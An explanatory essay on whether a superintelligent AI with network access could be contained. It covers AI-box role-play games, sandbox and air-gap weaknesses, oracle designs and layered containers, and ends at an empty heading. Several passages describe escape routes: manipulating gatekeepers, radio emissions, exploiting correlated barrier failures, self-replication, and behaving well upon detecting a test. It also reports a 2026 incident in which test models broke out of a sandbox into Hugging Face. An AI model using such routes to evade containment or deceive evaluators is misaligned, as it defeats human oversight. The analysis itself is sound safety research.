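# Why a superintelligent AI connected to the internet would be hard to contain

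## What it means for an AI to be contained, connected or loose

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI's effects on the world within limits its operators set. Older texts call it boxing or confinement. Much of the writing on it concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. No public evidence shows that anyone has built one. Researchers have argued for decades about whether people could contain one, and a recurring claim is that a sufficiently capable AI connected to computer networks is only a step or two from being uncontained. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what an AI physically is, because it depends on what would have to move, and through what, for the AI to get out.

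### The file and the machines that run it

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output falls short. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which over 100 experts contributed. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

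Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights. The file is stored in a data centre and does nothing on its own. To get output from the model, someone has to load the weights onto chips and run an input through them, which is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can do this, and copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training the model. An operator can also run the same weights many times in parallel, which is why writers describing one model often refer to "agents" in the plural.

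Inference only produces more data, usually text, and the software around the model turns that text into action. Developers write a program, known as scaffolding, that reads the output and treats certain passages as requests to search the web, run code or open a file. The program carries out each request, adds the result to the model's next input, and repeats the cycle until the task is done. Bengio and colleagues call a model with this equipment an AI agent, and one of their examples is Manus AI, a commercial agent that searches the web, develops software and makes purchases online. What a model can do depends on its tools, so the same weights can suggest an itinerary in a chat window or, with access to a booking tool, buy the tickets.

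### Limits and what passes through them

A channel is any route by which an AI can affect something outside its own computer, such as a network cable or a person who reads its answers. An AI with no channels would be useless, because nobody would learn anything from it. In practice, containment means choosing which channels to leave open and watching those.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets two requirements for a container that holds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability in all areas. The container must stop the AI from tampering with its surroundings without authorisation, and it must keep the operators' observations of the AI trustworthy. The second requirement matters because operators can't tell whether the limits still hold if the AI can rewrite their logs.

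The most common container is a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which an AI's actions should have no outside effect. One definition in the glossary entry *Sandbox* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes an environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from every system resource except those it is authorised to use. That exception matters because an AI taking a programming test often needs to install software packages, so its sandbox includes some way to fetch them, and that authorised route is a channel like any other. The incident table in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) records sandbox failures at several developers in 2026.

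An air gap is the physical separation of a computer from every outside network. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) adds that data may still cross the gap, but only by hand and under human control, as when a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. Even by this definition, then, an air-gapped computer can exchange data with other computers, though slowly.

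An AI can be both connected and contained. An assistant that reads web pages for its users has its operators' permission to be on the open internet, and it stays contained as long as its effects there remain within the limits they set. To keep it within those limits, the operators rely on the model's training and any filters and monitoring they run, not on isolation. An AI is loose, in the sense used here, once its effects have passed those limits, even if its weights have not moved.

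Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, don't fit this scheme well because anyone may download the weights and run them. Everyone with a copy is an operator and sets their own limits. Bengio and colleagues note that the safeguards a developer builds into such a model are much easier to remove than those on a model that stays on its developer's servers.

### Five conditions under one word

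Specialists have not agreed on terms for what happens when containment fails. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such failures from public information, cites a policy practitioner's complaint that "loss of control" is so poorly defined that it technically includes a chatbot getting round one guardrail. The study also reports a scale from the safety organisation Apollo Research that ranks events by severity. The lowest level covers events whose harm falls short of national consequences, the next covers severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and the highest covers events that are both maximally severe and permanent. For testing the claim about networks, it is more useful to classify events by what the AI has gained. The everyday word "escape" covers at least five such conditions.

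*Network reach* is the ability to send requests to the open internet, whether or not the weights have moved. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got from a sandbox to the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories from test runs inside OpenAI's own evaluation environment. An operator in that position can still shut the model down, whatever it has already done elsewhere.

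*Influence through people* does not require a network connection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in a role-playing experiment and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a monetary incentive to refuse. Babcock and colleagues cite the experiment along with replications by others. Because all the players were human, it is better evidence about gatekeepers than about machines. Still, an AI affects the world whenever an operator acts on its bad advice, even if its weights have not moved.

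*Copying out* is the transfer of an AI's own weights to hardware its operators do not control. The simplest example is theft by an employee, in which the AI plays no active part. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. An AI might also copy itself, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that agents have already attempted this in controlled tests. Internet access alone is not enough, since an AI may be able to send web requests without having any access to the file that holds its weights. Copied weights also do nothing until a computer runs them.

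*Self-sustained running* means an AI keeping itself going on outside hardware, including finding and paying for more of it. For example, an AI might earn money online and rent its own servers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes systems that might acquire computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. It also notes that some of these systems could spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm. They might also remain stoppable if the companies that rent out the servers can find them.

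An AI is *beyond recall* when no action available to operators or governments would stop every copy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework on the difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that is impossible to regain. Only the impossible cases count as beyond recall. An AI spread across a few hundred rented machines might be extremely costly to track down and still not qualify.

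A widely downloaded open-weight model is effectively beyond recall. Hosting sites can take it down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues see no way to roll back the copies already made. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks of released weights as spreading irreversibly. Such a model doesn't have to escape or keep itself running to be beyond recall, because people published it and people keep it running.

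Anyone who argues that network access would put an AI beyond recall must either show each step from access to that outcome or explain why people would copy and run the AI on its behalf.

### Counting boundary steps

A boundary step is one barrier that must fail before an AI can act on the open internet. The number of boundary steps measures how far the AI is from internet access, not from anything that might happen afterward.

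For an assistant with web browsing, the count is zero, because nothing has to fail for it to reach the internet. Its operators gave it access as a product feature. Shopping and research agents are in the same class. Filters and refusals may affect what such an assistant does online, but not whether it has access. If separate software blocked every address outside a short approved list, the count would rise to one.

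A sandbox that can use an internal service with internet access has a count of one. OpenAI's test environments were set up this way, fetching software packages from an internal service instead of contacting public libraries directly. This is reasonable, since it cuts direct contact with the internet and lets the work continue. But the sandbox is still deliberately connected to a machine that is online, so the barrier that matters is the service's ability to refuse requests it should not pass on. That barrier failed in July 2026, and the models had network reach.

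Escaping an air-gapped machine also takes at least one step, but a physical one. A person or a carried device has to cross the gap, so a flaw in some online service is not enough. The weak point is how often people and devices do cross. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, called the air gap a myth for modern industrial control systems, which need a steady supply of data from outside. It argued that when the cable is cut, staff turn to laptops and USB drives, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. The article granted that real air gaps exist in trivial systems and in very high-risk ones, and a system believed to be superintelligent would presumably count as high-risk. The Stuxnet worm, uncovered in 2010, reached an Iranian nuclear plant on a thumb drive. Stuxnet was going in, whereas an air-gapped AI's answers also have to come out if it is to be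 of any use. Babcock and colleagues also worry that hardware gives off radio signals and that developers create unintended connections to work around technical problems. If an engineer plugs in a network cable to fix a fault, the AI no longer needs anything to be carried across the gap.

The count also leaves out how strong each barrier is and whether the barriers fail together. Suppose three barriers would each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single flaw opens all three, they fail together one time in ten. One lesson OpenAI drew from its incident was that security controls have to be independent as well as robust. Independence is harder to rely on when an AI is good at finding flaws.

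If "a step or two" refers to network reach, it fairly describes how people already deploy AI, though it overestimates the distance for browsing assistants. People disagree about what a superintelligence could do from there and what anyone should do about it.

### Four positions

Some writers hold that any containment that left a superintelligence useful would be too loose to hold it. Others think containment can be engineered. Babcock and colleagues expect layers of imperfect mechanisms to help considerably, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) predicts that cybersecurity tools will substantially reduce the risk of escape. A third group thinks escape is the wrong thing to fear. *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018) makes a similar objection, criticizing containment research for assuming an AI pitted against everything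 else. A fourth group prefers openness and defence to containment, because more people can then study AI models and find their flaws while society becomes better able to absorb and recover from the harm that some models will do.

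## The case that no useful containment would hold

Nobody in this debate denies that people could seal off a computer. The pessimists' claim is that nobody would build a superintelligence just to seal it off, and that any opening wide enough to make it useful would also be wide enough for harm. Their argument has built up over thirty years of essays and books, and it comes to five premises:

1. An AI that is any use to its operators needs at least one channel to the outside.
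2. Every channel that can carry useful effects can also carry unwanted ones.
3. A superintelligence will find flaws in its containment that its keepers have missed.
4. The keepers have to succeed every time, while the AI may need to succeed only once.
5. Networks join almost everything, so a first success leads on to others.

If all five hold, any containment that leaves a superintelligence useful will fail sooner or later, and the failure will spread. The argument also assumes that the AI is pursuing something its operators would object to, since an AI with no reason to leave would not try to escape.

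The argument depends mostly on the premise about hidden flaws, which is that the AI would see openings its keepers don't. Hardly anyone disputes that a useful AI needs a channel, and any channel could carry something unwanted, but neither fact would matter much if the keepers could check everything that came through. The premises about single successes and networks only matter once something has already gone wrong. The premise about hidden flaws also has the least direct evidence, because nobody is known to have a superintelligence to test. The closest evidence comes from weaker systems, such as the OpenAI models that got out of a sandbox in July 2026. That incident shows that AI can already find weaknesses its developers have left open, but not that every container has one.

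### Safe but useless

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined about the most cautious form of containment anyone has proposed. Developers would build their AI inside a simulated world and watch it from outside until they knew whether it was safe. In a "leakproof singularity", machines would design ever more intelligent machines inside that world and nothing would get out. Chalmers concluded that this is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI that is useful or even interesting has to affect people. At a minimum they have to observe it, and observation moves information from the simulated world into ours.

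A leak of information does not by itself give the AI control over anything outside its containment. Astronomers receive information from distant stars without being controlled by them. Chalmers argues that the AI could get out by influencing the people who observe it. The developers presumably have some means of giving the AI more access, such as an internet connection, and an AI that can talk to them can offer reasons to do so. It might describe the diseases it would cure, or the people who will die in the coming days without its help. A superintelligence could work out from human psychology which messages would get it released. Even without a conversation, if it had read human texts, it could model the people watching and behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

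For this reason Chalmers thought a leakproof world would also have to keep information from leaking in. The AI should learn nothing about its makers, and its world should have as few design quirks as possible, since the AI might infer from them that somebody designed it. Today's leading models don't meet this condition, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

Chalmers wrote of a superintelligent AI that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He said this only of systems far beyond human level, and thought developers had a better chance of containing earlier ones. For those, he recommended building AI in virtual worlds, because he thought even a leaky virtual world was almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

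Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present containment as a dilemma in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them would be "safe, but useless". But AI developers want AI to cure cancer and transform engineering. Asking it to invent a new technology gives it a very rich channel to the outside world, whatever else the operators have locked down.

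Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Alice, the only human the AI may talk to. Her employers hope to get miraculous new technology through her. To deliver it, she will almost certainly have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, because if she understood them all, people could have invented the technology without the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can then act in the physical world through Alice.

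Alice can be entirely loyal and never decide to let the AI out, as somebody does in Chalmers's scenario. She follows instructions that her employers want her to follow, and nobody can tell what the finished product will do. Readers often take this as a claim that the AI would talk Alice into betraying her employers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently smart AI probably could, but they say their point is more general.

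The dilemma is most severe when nobody can check the AI's work. Suppose Alice asks for the factors of a very large number. She can quickly check the answer by multiplying them together, without knowing how the AI found them. If she asks for a drug instead, trials can show whether it treats the disease, but a two-year trial won't reveal an effect that takes ten years to appear. Much of what people want from AI, such as software or the design of a machine, falls between these cases. How much safety is lost therefore seems to depend on how hard the particular output is to verify, though Yudkowsky and Soares write as though any useful effect gives up the safety.

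*Relevant limited AI*, an article on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an AI at the easy end of that range. The AI sits in a shielded box, receives a mathematical statement, and may output only a formal proof of it. A separate, very simple program, whose exact code the AI doesn't know, checks the proof, reports 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then deletes the proof. If the checker works, the AI can't get a false theorem past it and can only choose whether to supply a valid proof. The article accepts that this system might be containable, but objects that nobody has a plan for saving the world that needs only a list of provable theorems.

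That is a very demanding standard of usefulness. Many mathematicians would value a reliable one-bit answer confirming that an open conjecture is true, so a machine that is both containable and somewhat useful seems possible. A narrower version of the pessimists' claim is still true: the containment most likely to hold rules out nearly everything that developers are building AI to do.

It would still help if everyone settled for the narrow machine, but the pessimists doubt that they would. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observes that boxing may only delay the danger until somebody less careful builds an unconstrained AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar point about building rules into an AI's mind. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the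 machine clearly less able, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. The reading-group guide also considers the more hopeful possibility that a controlled AI, even if it can't do everything, might help people reach a more stable situation before the careless project catches up.

Yudkowsky and Soares now regard the whole discussion as rather quaint, because companies connect their AIs anyway. Developers train models on machines that are online, let them run code, and sell assistants that can read a customer's email, since an assistant with more access earns more money. This description of the industry seems accurate, but Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as separate from the dilemma. They claim both that developers won't box their AIs and that boxing wouldn't work if they did. Commercial behaviour is good evidence for the first claim but almost no evidence for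 the second.

### Flaws the keepers miss

Vinge's essay contains the best-known argument for the premise about hidden flaws. Eric Drexler, a writer on the far limits of technology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use those results safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

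Those are years of the prisoner's time. At Vinge's ratio, a year in the house takes about half a minute outside, so the masters might have the fatal advice within minutes. *Technological Singularity*, another version of the essay from the same year, has the prisoner simply find "a way to escape". The wording about advice makes the stronger argument, because the masters keep the prisoner for advice and can't block it without giving up that purpose. Alice is in much the same position.

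A weakness of the thought experiment is that speed is the prisoner's only advantage. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it would resemble the stronger kind, remarking that a thousand years of dog thought might never add up to one human insight. A prisoner with centuries to think also has only the evidence that has come through the wall. If nobody has described the lock on the outside, extra time yields more guesses about it, and testing a guess may require doing something the masters can notice. Waiting one minute for their answer takes almost two years of the prisoner's time. Vinge makes a good case that a fast mind would be far better prepared than its keepers for every exchange, but a weaker case that this would be enough to escape.

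In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked what an AI's keepers would have to block. Boxing is one of his four main ways to limit what an AI can do. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), which argues from computability theory, lists the others as incentives, stunting (poorer hardware or data) and tripwires that shut the system down when it gets too dangerous. Bostrom divides boxing into physical and informational containment, according to the legal scholar John Danaher's summary of the relevant chapter for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology.

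Physical containment means putting the machine in a closed space and removing equipment, such as robotic arms, that it could use to break out. The keepers would also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals from the machine's own circuits. Danaher asks how many of his readers had thought of radio before he mentioned it. Keepers can deliberately block only the channels that someone has thought of, and Bostrom worried that a simple, sturdy-looking box would give its builders a false sense of security.

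The radio example can also support the other side, because engineers know how to deal with the problem once somebody has noticed it. The same is true of most flaws that people have identified, so the pessimists' case depends on flaws that nobody has identified yet. It is reasonable to guess that such flaws exist, given how often people overlook things, but nobody can count them or say whether a very simple container would have any.

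Informational containment restricts what the AI can learn and what it can say. In the strictest version, it receives typed questions and answers only yes or no. Bostrom was sceptical of this too, because somebody has to type the questions and read the answers. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of his book, quotes his remark that "human beings are not secure systems". Danaher concedes that an AI would find it hard to manipulate anyone with only yes-or-no answers. Limiting what the AI can learn is less reliable than it sounds, though, because a strong AI might infer a great deal from little data.

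People also weaken containment without the AI's involvement. Bostrom expected developers to lose patience with tripwires that kept halting their work, and thought some sponsors would not tolerate the loss of function that comes with physical confinement.

*Superintelligence 13* reports an objection from Brian Clegg, who reviewed Bostrom's book favourably but thought it gave too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. The objection is fair once the keepers have noticed trouble. It is weaker against the premise about hidden flaws, because keepers who have overlooked a channel are probably not watching it, and they have to know something is wrong before they cut the power.

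### The AI-box games

Human weakness is the only possible flaw in a container that anybody has tried to test with a game. People kept telling Yudkowsky that they could always just say no to an AI, so in 2002 he offered to play the AI himself. In a private text chat lasting at least two hours, the other player, the gatekeeper, tried to keep him in the box. If the gatekeeper succeeded, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game, in March, and $20 in the second, in July. Yudkowsky won both. In his recent account, in the material for the book, the gatekeeper staked $20 and he staked nothing, but according to his original page, he was the one who would pay.

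People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games for much larger stakes, won the first, lost the next two, and stopped.

The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a full set of rules and said he had voluntarily followed the ones for the AI's side in both games. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it knowingly and willingly, so tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including illogic and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up.

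Other rules favour the AI. A single gatekeeper has sole power to release it and may not consult friends during the game. The AI's player decides the result of any test inside the story. For example, if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can say that the AI has provided one, and the gatekeeper may not reply that it killed the patients.

The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more, and Yudkowsky has never published the transcripts. His reason was that critics would read the winning argument, say that it would never have worked on them, and learn nothing. Secrecy prevents that, but it also prevents anyone else from finding out what persuaded the gatekeepers. A gatekeeper might have given in because a win for the AI would draw attention to a danger that both players took seriously, in which case the result would not be evidence about a real box.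 Yudkowsky says there was no clever trick and that he did it "the hard way", but nobody outside the games can check.

Other people have played since. According to Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games and, like Yudkowsky, got out many times but not always. Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents came to him. An online player called Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported two wins and rewrote rules that had seemed inadequate. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes another game, which the gatekeeper found uninteresting. One commenter on that account had never lost as gatekeeper, and another planned to give the same refusal to every offer and be bored for two hours.

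Five games can't settle much. Even if Yudkowsky's opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%, at 95% confidence. But they were volunteers, and the first two thought a box was a sensible plan. Money may also have mattered, since both of his losses came in games with large stakes. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game later said that he had intended to be indifferent to the money and curious about the methods, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win. He continued to support boxing for modestly superhuman systems.

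Some differences between the game and a real box would make escape more likely, and others would make it less likely. A real superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky and have far longer than an evening. Real gatekeepers would have much more at stake than $20, and they could take time over a request or show it to colleagues. Nobody knows which differences matter more. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but even one loss by a gatekeeper refutes the claim that nobody could ever be persuaded to let the AI out.

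The games have no bearing on Alice. Under Yudkowsky's rules, a gatekeeper who accepts the blueprint of a machine that would obviously free a real AI has not lost, because the gatekeeper never agreed to release the AI. The games therefore leave out the escape route that he and Soares now emphasise.

### How small chances add up

This case assumes that keepers have to succeed every time, which is hard partly because small chances of failure add up. Suppose an AI has 20 channels, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given week. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured real ones. A year contains 20 × 52 = 1,040 channel-weeks, so the chance of getting through it without a failure is 0.999^1040, or about 35%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 65%.

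A second barrier of the same strength could be added to every channel. If the two barriers on a channel fail independently, both fail in the same week one time in a million (0.001 × 0.001), and the chance of a breach during the year falls to about 0.1%. If instead the second barrier fails in 10% of the cases where the first one does, the chance of a breach during the year is about 10%.

| Protection on each of the 20 channels | Chance of a breach in a given week, per channel | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
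|---|---|---|
| One barrier | 1 in 1,000 | about 65% |
| Two barriers, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Two barriers, second fails in 10% of the cases where the first does | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
| Two barriers, second fails in half of those cases | 1 in 2,000 | about 41% |

In this table, adding barriers works extremely well if they are independent. A modest link between them makes a breach during the year nearly a hundred times as likely, although two linked barriers are still much safer than one. The risk also accumulates, so a 10% chance of a breach each year becomes about 40% over five years.

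Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidents, such as a power cut in one building and a typing error in another. It is not reasonable for a capable adversary, which can wait until both barriers have gaps at the same time. The barriers may also share an operating system, or a design team with the same blind spots. Even if they have nothing else in common, they face the same AI, and if it gets through one, that is evidence that it may get through the next. For an AI much better at finding flaws than the people who built the barriers, 10% might be optimistic.

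Operators can also lower the chance of a breach by closing channels. With two channels instead of 20, and only one barrier on each, the chance of a breach in a year is about 10%, the same as with 20 channels and a linked second barrier. But each channel they close makes the AI less useful to them.

The calculation assumes that the odds of a breach are the same every week. In practice, an AI might raise them by learning from failed attempts, or its keepers might lower them by finding and repairing flaws. The calculation also counts every breach equally, however severe. The keepers can tolerate several breaches if they notice and reverse each one within the hour. The premise requires at least one breach that they can't reverse, and how likely that is depends on what lies beyond the first barrier.

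### From one success to the next

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that being on a computer with an internet connection is hardly a limitation, since the world is already wired together. An AI online can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do. To get physical work done, it can pay people, trick them, blackmail them or simply ask, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take over robots. They suspect that a superintelligence might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

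The evidence for this view comes from AI systems that were not trying very hard to influence people. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less, so many users demanded its return that some of the company's researchers were surprised. Language models have also planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. In another case, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, without trying to.

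These cases are good evidence that software can get people to act without having a body, but weaker evidence that one success leads to another. The people at the parade presumably went home, and OpenAI still had possession of GPT-4o after the campaign for it. To gain something lasting, an AI would have to use its internet access to get money, accounts or computing power, and then use those to get past further barriers. An internet connection lets it try to get into many systems, but most of them have their own security.

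The July 2026 incident is closer to what the premise describes, because the models went on from OpenAI's sandbox to Hugging Face. The incident involved at least two systems, but the models were far from unstoppable. Whether a superintelligence could keep going depends again on whether it would find flaws that the owners of each new system had missed. Most of those owners would also be at a disadvantage compared with a developer testing a dangerous model, who at least knows that it is there. A hospital or a bank has built its defences against ordinary criminals and may not know that anything else is trying to get in.

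## The case that containment can be engineered

People who think engineers could contain a powerful AI argue that containment fails mostly because developers put little effort into it. They rarely defend the containers that developers use now. Developers leave machines connected because it is convenient, and they confine their models with software that wasn't designed to hold a clever adversary. If this view is right, the failures so far reflect a small effort, and a serious one might do much better.

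### Inspecting what comes out

Drexler made an early proposal of this kind in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book mainly about machines that would build things atom by atom. Such machines might do great damage if they copied themselves in the open, so he suggested that researchers work on them inside tiny sealed laboratories. Only information could leave a laboratory, and breaking it open would destroy its contents. People could then take their time examining a design before anyone built it outside. Drexler wanted to contain machines with superhuman intelligence in much the same way.

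The sealed laboratory works better for containing molecules than for containing an AI. It makes molecules safe by letting out only information, but a superintelligence would use information to influence people. With an AI, most of the safety therefore has to come from the inspection, which Vinge attacked with his example of the prisoner and the "helpful advice".

Nearly thirty years later, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed making AI safer by limiting what it knows. (MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest description of something.) He assumed that AI can already improve itself without any obvious limit, that nobody understands its inner workings or has a complete solution to controlling it, and that people will use it anyway. He would have such an AI write the smallest system that can still learn. Keeping the system small removes whatever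 it doesn't need for learning, including vocabulary and facts about the world. The system can't recover these by reasoning alone, because logic doesn't reveal whether its makers speak Chinese or English. Developers would teach separate copies only what each job requires, such as the aerodynamics of a very fast aircraft. They could also return a copy to its saved state after each task so that it didn't accumulate information.

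This partly answers Chalmers's worry that an AI would model the people watching it, since an AI that has never learned about people would have little basis for doing so. But Drexler admits that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of everyday knowledge, and that specialists that are safe individually might be risky in combination. His plan also relies on self-improvement arriving before the AI is dangerous enough to sabotage the work, and the leading developers aren't building the kind of AI it calls for.

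### An AI that only answers questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, examined an "Oracle AI" that could know a great deal about the world but would do nothing except answer questions. It has no robot arms, network connection or other equipment through which it could act directly. It can still have a stored library, because reading a local copy of an encyclopedia sends nothing out. Its only remaining connections to the outside world are the questions going in, the answers coming out and the physical side effects of a running computer. They also considered wiping the oracle's memory between questions, so that it couldn't build up a plan over many conversations.

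An oracle would still be very useful. It could suggest experiments, design materials, and answer questions about how to build safer AI. It would be less convenient than an AI that does the job itself, because people would have to carry out each suggestion.

The three concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on the same design, this is partly because people remain vulnerable to traps and manipulation, and might simply come to depend on the oracle. The paper nonetheless calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs" and proposes many further precautions.

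"Strictly" is defensible if people treat the two machines alike, because an AI with more equipment could achieve anything through its answers that an oracle could. But an operator who believes that the box makes the AI safe might act on advice that they would have checked if it had come from an AI with an internet connection. An oracle is also easy to convert into an agent. The first popular chatbots were fairly close to oracles, and developers later built agents from the same kind of model.

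The oracle design also prevents more if operators limit how much the oracle can output. Suppose an AI's weights take up a trillion bytes, or eight trillion bits, and its operators let it answer one four-option multiple-choice question a second. Each answer carries two bits, so sending out the weights would take four trillion seconds, or about 127,000 years. A channel this narrow effectively prevents the AI from copying itself out through its answers. It does far less to prevent the AI from influencing people, because a single answer might decide whether a government closes a power station. Babcock and colleagues think that allowing only a few multiple-choice questions would stop an AI from persuading people to release it, but would also make the AI much less useful and much harder to develop and study.

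### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues doubted that competitive developers would accept such tight limits, so in their 2016 survey they asked whether less burdensome containment could still help during testing. They argue that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for, and that an AI that suspects there is an outside world will probably want to influence it. Developers learn about an AI's goals mainly by testing it, so they may have to run unsafe tests to find out whether testing is safe.

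The survey sets six requirements for a container:

- It allows only the inputs and outputs that the developers intend. This excludes internet access, and also less obvious channels such as deleted files that are still on a disk.
- Its logs and debugging tools show what the AI actually computed, whatever the AI might prefer the developers to see.
- It checks that the AI is operating correctly and shuts it down if it isn't. The AI can neither remove these checks nor inspect them in detail.
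- It can repeat a run exactly, so that developers can reproduce odd behaviour and study it.
- It can return the hardware to a clean state after a test.
- It prevents experiments that share hardware, or run at the same time, from communicating with each other.

An air gap closes many unintended channels but does little for the other five requirements.

Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that no software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Sandboxes and virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside real ones) had a history of security flaws, and researchers were still finding more. Graphics chips, which do much of the computing for AI, shared memory with the rest of the machine but lacked the protections of ordinary processors. Babcock and colleagues nonetheless believed that developers could build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new components.

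Their approach was to overlap imperfect barriers, so that an AI couldn't probe the outer ones until it had broken the inner ones, and to watch for the first break so that people could shut the AI down before it got further. This weakens the pessimists' premise that the keepers have to succeed every time while the AI may need to succeed only once. If detection works, the AI has to get through several barriers in a row without anyone noticing a single mistake. The keepers lose this advantage if the AI can defeat the detection along with the barrier. Some escape routes also bypass most of the barriers. For example, the AI could persuade an operator through the answers it is allowed to send out of the container.

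The survey also concludes only that containers would help developers test AIs that *approach* human-level ability at understanding the world. Babcock and colleagues wanted a safety margin in case an AI turned out to be much more intelligent than expected. But past some level of intelligence they would not let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations, and past a higher level they would handle even its log files with great care. Their survey is a good argument that developers could test early, roughly human-level systems much more safely than they otherwise would, but a much weaker argument that people could run a superintelligence and use what it produced.

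### Who sets the rules

Supporters of containment argue that people can contain a superintelligence because they choose the conditions it starts in. Pessimists sometimes compare the task to playing chess against a far better player, who is sure to win even though nobody can predict the winning move. But a competent player with a king and a rook can normally force checkmate against a lone king, however good the opponent is. Supporters say proper containment would put the AI in a similarly weak position from the start.

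The reply works fairly well against the AI-box games. Under Yudkowsky's rules, one gatekeeper had sole power to release the AI and had to keep talking to it. A laboratory could instead train its staff to expect manipulation, rotate them so that nobody spends too long with the AI, and give the people who talk to it no means of releasing it. These measures would make the AI's task much harder than Yudkowsky's was, but they would not help with Alice, who never has to release anything.

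It works less well for computers, because chess has a few short rules that both players know completely, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a modern computer can be made to do. Babcock and colleagues give the example of Nintendo's Mario games. Nintendo's programmers wrote all the rules, yet human players found bugs that let them skip straight to the victory screen and even run their own programs. The survey describes a hypothetical AI whose only aim is a high score. It exploits such bugs, then finds more in the computer running the game, and ends up on a server from which it might discover the internet. The AI treats bugs as ordinary facts about its world, as people treat electricity, and never sets out to escape.

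Nintendo alone wrote the rules, but it didn't know what all of them were. The argument that "we control the rules" is therefore most convincing when a system is simple enough for people to check completely, or when a connection is physically missing.

### Holding it long enough

A container may not have to last forever. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a confinement protocol that might delay harm from superintelligence while letting people benefit from superintelligence. Drexler suggests that people could use such a delay to study the long-term problem of control, experiment with AI that might surprise them, and perhaps apply superintelligent problem-solving to managing superintelligence.

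A container is much less likely to fail over a short period than a long one. If it has a 10% chance of failing in a year, and the risk is steady, it has only about a 0.4% chance of failing during a two-week test. Steady risk is a reasonable assumption for accidents, but it is less reasonable for Vinge's prisoner, who would experience those two weeks as about 38,000 years.

The developers also have to use the delay well. Suppose they test an AI for two weeks in a perfect container, and it behaves well because it has detected the test. They then connect it to the internet themselves. The container held, but it did not make the release any safer, and everyone now trusts the AI more.

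### Cutting the cable

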